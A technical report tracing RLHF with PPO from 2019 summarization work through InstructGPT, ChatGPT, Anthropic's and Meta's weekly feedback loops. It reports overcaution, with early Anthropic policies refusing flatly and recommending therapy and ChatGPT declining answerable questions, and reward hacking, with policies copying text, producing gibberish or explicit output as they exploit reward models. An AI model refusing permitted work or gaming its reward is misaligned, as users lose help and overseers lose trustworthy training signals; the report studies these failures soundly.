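e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

If the divergence is above the target, β rises and the penalty for drifting grows. For example, if the target is 10 and the measured value is 13, the relative error of 0.3 is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. That is the largest change possible in one adjustment, so doubling β takes 35 adjustments. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats means that the tokens the policy chooses are typically about 1.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. For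 summaries, β stayed fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

This penalty serves a different purpose from PPO's own limit on each update, although the 2017 paper also included a KL penalty with an adaptive coefficient, β.

| | PPO's limit on each update | KL penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | π_old, replaced every round | π_ref, frozen for the whole run |
| Enters the calculation through | the loss, as clipping or a penalty | the reward, and therefore the advantages |
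| Guards against | steps too large for the current batch | text that the reward model cannot judge |

PPO's limit and the penalty cannot replace each other. PPO limits each step, but small steps add up. If a token's probability rises by 20% every round, the edge of the usual clipping band, it goes from 0.1% to nearly 100% in 38 rounds, and these runs had thousands of rounds. The penalty is not enough alone because a policy can be close to the reference model on average and still take a step that its latest batch doesn't justify.

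### Online and offline labels

After the Pong result, Ziegler and colleagues expected a reward model trained only on GPT-2's original samples to misjudge the new policy's text. Their online runs therefore collected labels throughout training. With N responses planned in total, L_0 labels at the start and L by the end, the number required before response n was

L_0 + (L − L_0) · [1 − (1 − n/N)²]

Labelers had to finish three quarters of the later labels by halfway through training, and training paused if they fell behind. The software retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the original GPT-2 and using all the labels collected so far.

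For the style tasks, labelers preferred the policy trained with 5,000 labels, all on the original model's samples, to plain GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for cheerful text and 86% for descriptive text. Policies trained with the online schedule did no better, and increasing the number of labels to 20,000 helped little.

Summarization needed far more labels. The main model used 60,000, collected online. The table gives the share of 1,024 articles or posts on which a majority of three labelers preferred its summary to the alternative:

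| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Same method, 60,000 labels collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 labels collected online | 40% | 62% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |

Online collection did better on both datasets (the paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, not 64%). But on TL;DR the online model lost to one trained on half as many labels, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can be about as large as the online advantage. The team did not repeat runs with different seeds, because each repeat would have required new human labels. The evidence that summarization needs online labels is therefore suggestive at best.

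### Copied summaries and a reversed sign

The researchers thought the human summaries were better than the trained model's, even though the model had a 96% win rate against human writers. The model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the source for Reddit posts, and 98% for news articles. It was selective about what it copied, and nearly always skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello".

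The one real advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset and found 26 accurate ones for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 from the model fine-tuned on human summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements and did not mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also much faster than checking a paraphrase. OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggests that labelers who wanted to work quickly chose the summary that copied. If so, PPO and the reward model both worked as intended, and the problem was in the labels.

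Two researchers picked the same best response out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Researchers and labelers agreed much less often, between 38% and 46% of the time. This is a range because the paper's text and appendix give different figures.

Another failure came from a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores. Normally this would also have rewarded drift from GPT-2 and produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the penalty still held the policy to natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. The KL penalty only limits drift from GPT-2, so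 it kept the text fluent but could not correct the reward.

### From a live stream of labels to batches

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models and a different way of collecting labels. They sent labelers a large batch of comparisons, then retrained their models on everything collected so far before preparing the next batch. They kept the reward model fixed while training a policy with PPO.

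The 2019 team had already planned this change, for practical reasons. According to OpenAI, online collection required labels within about 30 minutes, and carefully checking a labeler's work takes longer. By the time the quality system identified a poor labeler, the reward model had already been trained on some of the bad labels. The online system was also hard to debug, because a fault in labeling, reward modeling or PPO stopped all three. In 2020 the researchers put label quality ahead of keeping the reward model up to date with the policy, which had been their priority in 2019.

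Across the batches, labelers compared human-written summaries with samples from many models, including earlier policies. The paper lists about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and nearly 65,000 for the last. About 23% of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO. The team had no systematic plan for choosing the sources and thought a simpler procedure would probably work as well.

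OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes much closer supervision of labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the financial reason to hurry. New labelers went through paid training on examples that the researchers had also judged. After that, they had a shared chat room, regular feedback and occasional video calls. Before reading the post or comparing its two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss.

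When comparing two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, when labelers chose among four responses. Unlike in 2019, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on harder comparisons, at about 65% when both summaries came from the same PPO policy. This is a problem for any schedule of collecting comparisons that follows the policy closely, because the newest samples are also the hardest to judge consistently.

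### Results on Reddit posts

The policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights and were built like GPT-3. Both started from supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. PPO trained each on one million summaries, with four passes over each batch, λ = 0.95 and a fixed β of 0.05. The critic was a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model. In 2019 the policy and critic had shared a network, and Stiennon and colleagues found that separating them gave higher rewards because updates to the critic could no longer damage the policy early in training. Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

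Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The larger policy's summaries were preferred 70% of the time. These results were partly due to length, because labelers liked longer summaries and the policies wrote close to the limit of 48 tokens. Statistically correcting for length lowered the larger policy's rate to 65%. The human summaries were also a modest standard, since Reddit users wrote them for their own posts. Labelers gave them a perfect score 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger policy.

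The copying problem had gone. Measured by shared word pairs, the larger policy copied slightly less than the supervised model of the same size. Better labels may have helped, but so may the starting point. In 2019, a policy that began from supervised fine-tuning copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit posts, even with the old labels. The 2020 project changed the models, the data, the critic and the supervision of labelers all at once, and neither team directly compared online with batched collection. The results therefore show that batched collection can work well, but not that it works better than online collection. They also don't rule out compromises between the two, such as the weekly rounds of feedback that developers tried from 2022.

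### Pushing the reward model too far

Optimizing a policy too far against a fixed reward model makes its outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training policies against their third reward model with different values of β and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. The policy ended up 3.8 nats from the supervised model with a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labelers' preference for them fell while the predicted preference kept rising, until higher scores corresponded to worse summaries. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. Beyond that point the reward model had few good examples to learn from, which may be why its scores stopped being informative.

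The most extreme policy had drifted 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts had the same structure and misspellings, and often the same swear words, though they still gave the rough gist. The final reward models also had simpler weaknesses. The larger one scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases.

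The two main policies, trained with a β of 0.05 against the last reward models, ended at KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. The researchers had no formula for choosing this distance, so they trained several policies and paid people to read the results. Fitted formulas relating quality to KL divergence were not published until 2022.

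## InstructGPT and one PPO update worked through (2022)

The summarization projects trained a model for a single task. Customers of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, wanted GPT-3 to produce stories, translations, business ideas and explanations of code. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the 2020 method to whatever these customers asked for. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights, the largest being the same size as GPT-3.

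### Prompts and labelers

To train a model to follow instructions, OpenAI needed examples of instructions, but few people sent any to GPT-3. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early model on their demonstrations, released it in early 2021, and collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI notified customers that it could use these prompts for training. The team kept at most about 200 prompts per customer and removed personal information from the training prompts. It also put all of a customer's prompts into the same split of the data, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

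The prompts went into three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a demonstration of a good response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The PPO prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. About 46% of customers' prompts asked for text such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were open questions, and 11% asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

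OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Because some prompts would be offensive or delicate, it first had candidates flag sensitive texts, rank responses, and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech, because OpenAI could not legally select contractors by demographic group.

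When a user asked for something harmful, the labelers had to decide whether a helpful answer was a good one. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one people later used to judge the policy.

### Learning from rankings

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. A labeler who reads nine responses thus supplies 36 comparisons, but they overlap heavily, because each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together in one gradient step and averaging their losses:

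L_RM = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The sum runs over all pairs of responses to the prompt, with y_c ranked above y_r. The network now scores each response only once per pass, which also saves computation. Averaging gives a prompt with nine responses no more weight than a prompt with four. The team dropped ties and used 64 prompts per step, or up to 2,304 comparisons.

These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the team could add a constant to every score. It chose one that gave the labelers' demonstrations an average score of zero. Most of the ranked responses came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and some came from earlier PPO policies.

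### Four networks in memory

During the last step, PPO works with four networks. For the largest InstructGPT model they were:

| Network | Weights | Changes during PPO | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | yes | writes the responses |
| Reference model | 175 billion | no | supplies token probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward model | 6 billion | no | scores each finished response |
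| Value function | 6 billion | yes | predicts the remaining reward at each token |

The policy and the reference model start as the same supervised model, and the value function starts as a copy of the reward model. PPO needs only the probabilities that the old policy π_old gave to the sampled tokens. The software can store these with the batch, so π_old does not require a fifth network.

The two large networks take up most of the memory. At two bytes per weight, each takes 350 gigabytes. The policy also needs a copy of its weights at four bytes each, another 700 gigabytes, and the optimizer keeps further statistics for every weight. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-weight reward model and value function for policies of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion weights could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, so it was a worse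 starting point for the value function. PPO would also have needed far more memory and compute with networks of that size.

The appendix gives these settings for PPO:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses over the whole run | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 |
| Responses per minibatch | 64 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 |
| Clipping band for the importance ratio | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.02 |
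| Discount γ | 1 (no discounting) |

These numbers imply 500 rounds of eight gradient steps each, or 4,000 steps in total, with each prompt used about eight times. The run was about a quarter as long as those of the 2020 summarization policies and reused its samples less.

The team chose several settings by asking people to rate the results. Ratings were poor with no KL penalty and with β = 2, and best with β between 0.01 and 0.02. In tests on the smallest model, batches of 512 did better than smaller or larger ones. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than 64, but the team used 64 because it kept the processors busier. For the two smaller models, PPO without the pretraining text described below diverged at every learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶, even with clipping on.

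### One update by hand

Suppose the policy writes a response of three tokens, and the reward model scores it at 1.0. To make the KL penalty easier to see, let β be 0.1, five times InstructGPT's value. The log-ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for the three tokens. The first token is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, while the second is less likely.

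PPO charges the penalty token by token. Each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the score:

r_1 = −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05

r_2 = −0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.02

r_3 = 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

The rewards add up to 0.96, which is the score minus the penalty for the whole response. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

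Next come the critic's predictions. Let them be 0.6 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The value after the end of the response is zero. Without discounting, the surprise at each token is its reward plus the change in the prediction:

δ_1 = −0.05 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.05

δ_2 = 0.02 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.12

δ_3 = 0.99 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.19

GAE turns these surprises into advantages. The calculation is easiest from the last token backwards, because each advantage is the token's own surprise plus λ times the next token's advantage. With λ = 0.95, as in the 2020 summarization work, this gives

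Â_3 = 0.19

Â_2 = 0.12 + 0.95 × 0.19 ≈ 0.301

Â_1 = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.301 ≈ 0.335

All three advantages are positive because the response received more reward than the critic predicted. The first token has the largest advantage even though its own reward was negative. Only 0.05 of its 0.335 comes from its own temporal-difference error, and the rest comes from the errors at the two tokens after it. Removing the penalty (β = 0) would raise the first token's advantage modestly, to about 0.376.

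The same numbers also train the critic. The rewards that followed its three predictions were 0.96, 1.01 and 0.99, so the predictions were too low by 0.36, 0.31 and 0.19, and the squared-error loss raises all three.

If this response is in the first minibatch of the round, the policy has not changed since it wrote the tokens. Every ratio is 1, and the gradient is

0.335 ∇log π_θ(a_1 | s_1) + 0.301 ∇log π_θ(a_2 | s_2) + 0.19 ∇log π_θ(a_3 | s_3)

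Now suppose that the response is in the last of the eight minibatches. Seven updates on other responses have already changed the shared weights, and the first token's probability has risen from 20% to 26%. Its ratio is 1.3, outside the band, and PPO compares two terms:

ρ_1 Â_1 = 1.3 × 0.335 ≈ 0.436

clip(ρ_1) Â_1 = 1.2 × 0.335 ≈ 0.403

The minimum is the clipped value, 0.403, so the first token contributes no gradient. The second and third tokens still contribute gradients if their ratios are inside the clipping range.

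With a single pass over the batch, PPO uses each response for only one gradient step, so a token that is already out of range at that step has no direct influence on the policy in that round. With several passes, the same token could have contributed on the first pass and gone out of range on a later one.

The KL penalty stays fixed during the round because the software calculates the rewards once, before the updates begin. The first token's log-ratio to the reference model has grown by log 1.3, from 0.5 to about 0.76. If the policy generates the same token in the same place in the next round, the deduction will be 0.076 instead of 0.05.

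### Mixing in the original training text

PPO made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had handled well. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that developers would avoid a training method that carried a high one. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second term to the objective:

E[R(x, y)] + κ E[log π_θ(z)]

The first term is the usual average score after the KL penalty. In the second, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, so this term is ordinary next-token training. (The paper writes the coefficient κ as γ, which stands for the discount in this report.) For each minibatch, the software adds the PPO gradient to κ = 27.8 times the pretraining gradient and takes one step. The team used eight pieces of pretraining text for every response, about two million pieces in total, which doubled the training time.

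The table gives results for the versions with 175 billion weights, on prompts without worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: counting and comparing facts in a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag: picking the plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
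| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers. The added text recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and about two thirds of it on translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered little on DROP, but the supervised model scored almost as badly there, so PPO probably caused only a small part of that loss. The comparison is inexact because PPO started from a separate supervised model, trained with fewer passes over the demonstrations and with some pretraining text already mixed in. With a few worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3, so it still had the skill.

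The team also tried to restore the scores by increasing the KL penalty, which already holds the policy near its starting point. They tested this on the smallest model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even with β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, which seldom resemble these benchmarks, while the pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing.

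PPO-ptx slows the loss of these skills but does not stop it. When the team trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them. Training on the pretraining text can also reintroduce that text's faults, so the paper suggests filtering it for toxic content. "InstructGPT" usually refers to the PPO-ptx models, and the results below are for those models.

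### What the labelers preferred

The main test measured how often labelers preferred a model's response to that of the supervised model with 175 billion weights. By this measure, the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights beat GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised model about 73% of the time and to GPT-3 85% of the time.

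GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because most of the test prompts were instructions and it had not been trained to follow them. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they gave GPT-3 an introductory text to make it follow instructions, chosen by reward model score in a competition between two of them. InstructGPT still won 71% of the time. Second, they used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

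The 73% figure bears most directly on the reinforcement learning step, since both models had learned from demonstrations. But it doesn't isolate PPO's effect, because InstructGPT also benefited from 33,000 ranked prompts that the supervised model never trained on, and the study did not test another way of learning from those rankings.

Truthfulness improved too. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters judged its answers truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. With an automatic grader, the largest model's rate rose from 25% to 69%, but according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scores overstated the gains. The smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3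 model of the same size.

How toxic InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3 depended on the instructions. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request, the two were about equal. Because InstructGPT had learned to do what users asked, it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, with an average score of 0.40 from an automatic classifier against 0.29 for GPT-3. On two tests of social bias, it did no better than GPT-3.

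Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes trace back to the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories. The training prompts contained few questions with false premises.

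This training took little compute compared with building GPT-3. The largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because so little training can teach a model only a limited amount.

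### Whose preferences the model learned

The reward model predicts the choices of about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%. To save money, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. When several people judged the same responses, they agreed about 73% of the time, so a good deal of disagreement doesn't show up in the data.

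To test whether InstructGPT suited only its own labelers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that produced no training data and took no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the excluded group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Both tests show that the results carry over to similar workers. However, the second group came from the same two companies, so its choices are weak evidence of what people with other languages or backgrounds would prefer.

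The researchers' own preferences also influenced the training. They wrote the labelers' instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and had selected people who agreed with their judgements. Customers influenced it through their prompts, which determined the situations the policy was trained on. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which skewed the group toward their networks. Labelers had to guess from the prompt what a customer wanted the response for.

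Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. For example, they suggest giving a minority group's judgements more weight for text that mainly affects that group. The reward model's single score does not allow for this, because it averages over whoever supplied the labels.

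### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, it noted in a footnote that the released models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, which summarizes a description OpenAI published later, text-davinci-002 learned by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO. Experiments on text-davinci-002 are therefore not evidence about PPO, although some researchers at first thought they were.

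OpenAI (2022) stated that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. To collect data for the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

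The ChatGPT announcement gives no dataset sizes, clipping range or KL coefficient, so outsiders cannot tell how closely its PPO matched the published InstructGPT settings. The InstructGPT paper is the closest thing to a public specification. According to Lambert, it was widely known that ChatGPT used a variant of PPO, and many early efforts by others built on that. Repeated rounds of training also became normal practice. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training as many rounds of generating and scoring new responses, with PPO as one of several possible optimizers.

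OpenAI acknowledged that the first ChatGPT was often wordy and overused certain phrases. The company attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough, and to overoptimization of the reward model. ChatGPT also gave plausible but wrong answers. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

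## Collecting feedback while the model trains (2022 to 2026)

OpenAI repeated ChatGPT's cycle of ranking, reward modeling and PPO several times. One pass is seldom enough, because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data, and PPO changes the responses. After a few hundred updates, the policy may write longer, smoother or stranger answers than any people have compared. The reward model still scores these answers, but it was trained on comparisons of an older policy's answers.

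In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Meta on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They collected comparisons in batches in late 2024 and retrained the reward model on all the data after each batch. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the annotators' choice higher. Guessing would give 50%.

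| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each version of the reward model scored 11 to 16 points lower on the next batch than on its own. Retraining closed the gap and barely reduced scores on older batches. On a harder dataset, for which annotators chatted live with the model, the September version scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.3% on the next, which is about chance. The users, the prompts and the product also changed between batches, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from changes in the policy. Meta trained these chatbots with online DPO and GRPO, two alternatives to PPO. But the reward models were standard Bradley-Terry models, and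 they would become outdated under PPO for the same reason.

### The loop

The remedy is to keep collecting labels on what the policy writes now:

1. Deploy one or more recent snapshots of the policy in a chat interface for raters.
2. Show the raters two responses at a time and record which one they choose.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones, set some aside for testing, and retrain the reward model.
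4. Run PPO against the new reward model.
5. Have raters compare the new policy with earlier ones, then return to the first step.

Developers often call this online training, a term easily confused with on-policy learning. PPO samples new responses in every round, however old the labels are. The labels and the reward model stay fixed for a whole PPO run, so they go out of date. A cycle of about a week is a compromise between OpenAI's 2019 system, which needed labels within half an hour, and the large, slow batches of 2020.

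### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the loop at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

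OpenAI had screened its labelers for agreement with researchers. Anthropic instead spot-checked its workers' writing, guessing that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. Anthropic's researchers and workers later agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. Anthropic did not expect workers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

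The data came in three parts, each from better models than the last:

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | the starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | the best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | PPO policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

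Each week the team trained new reward models and policies from scratch. It often deployed several snapshots at once, partly because reinforcement learning lowers a policy's entropy, so a single policy might have given the workers little variety to choose from.

For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two responses. This made the conversations more harmful, which helped find weaknesses but was less useful for training. The comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal was enough for a high score, and refusing is easier to learn than helping. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts during PPO, and advised others to have workers choose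 the better response instead.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the first two datasets alone. Bai and colleagues point out that this comparison was unfair because the online policies had about 20% more data and better PPO settings, including four passes over each batch instead of one. They therefore ran a controlled test on helpfulness. They trained one policy on the 44,000 base comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three datasets. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

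The test is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses. It is weaker evidence for weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no PPO policy and no weekly cycle. Comparing rejection sampling data with online data would have separated the effect of better responses from that of weekly updates. The workers may also have improved at the job during the project, which would favour the later data.

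Newer comparisons are also harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time on base data, 70% on rejection sampling data and 67% on online data. As both responses improve, the differences between them shrink, so each further improvement takes more labels.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient β at 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether. Their policies therefore moved away from the starting model almost freely. For much of training, the gain in average score grew in proportion to the square root of the divergence:

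E_{π_θ}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] ≈ c · √D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting policy and c is a constant. A policy at 16 nats has gained about twice as much as a policy at 4 nats.

The divergence is flat at the starting policy, as in TRPO, so a small change of size d produces a divergence proportional to d². The average reward generally isn't flat there, because nobody has yet optimized the policy for it, so it changes in proportion to d. Reward therefore grows like the square root of the divergence. In the earlier example of two greetings, "Hello" scores 2.0, "Hi" scores 1.0, and each starts at 50%. Raising "Hello" to 60% adds 0.1 to the average score, at a divergence of 0.020. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.082.

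This argument holds only for small changes. The divergences in these runs, typically below 100 nats, could still mean a small change at each token, because a response could have up to 128 tokens. Bai and colleagues conjecture that developers could use the line to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given score.

The line describes the reward model's score, which can differ from people's opinions of the responses. To check the scores, the team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and ran PPO against one of the two. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for PPO gave higher scores than the other. In the online runs, too, crowdworkers saw less improvement than the reward model predicted. Much of that gap arose because the predictions were based on single replies to other models' conversations,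 whereas the workers chatted with the policies from the first turn.

### Llama 2 and its fourteen batches

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight chatbot with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches totaling 1,418,091 comparisons, growing from 5,561 in the first batch to 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Meta collected labels on the latest version before each new round of tuning because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. As the chatbot improved, annotators rated a growing share of their choices "negligibly better" or "unsure".

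Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because a detailed answer about making a bomb is both helpful and unsafe. PPO used the safety score if the prompt might lead to an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On safety comparisons, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was larger on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

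Annotators also rated how much better their choice was, on a four-step scale. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no place for this information, so Meta added a margin m:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

In one version, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest rating. If the chosen response scores 2.0 points more than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is about 0.13, which leaves training little to correct. A margin of 3 raises the loss to about 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. The margins improved accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. Margins a third as large gave about the same overall accuracy, 63.0%.

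Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth of the project's five main versions. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The smaller models trained on the same chosen responses. The third version, which learned only from the second version's samples, became worse at rhyming poems, so Meta brought back the best samples from all earlier versions. After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling.

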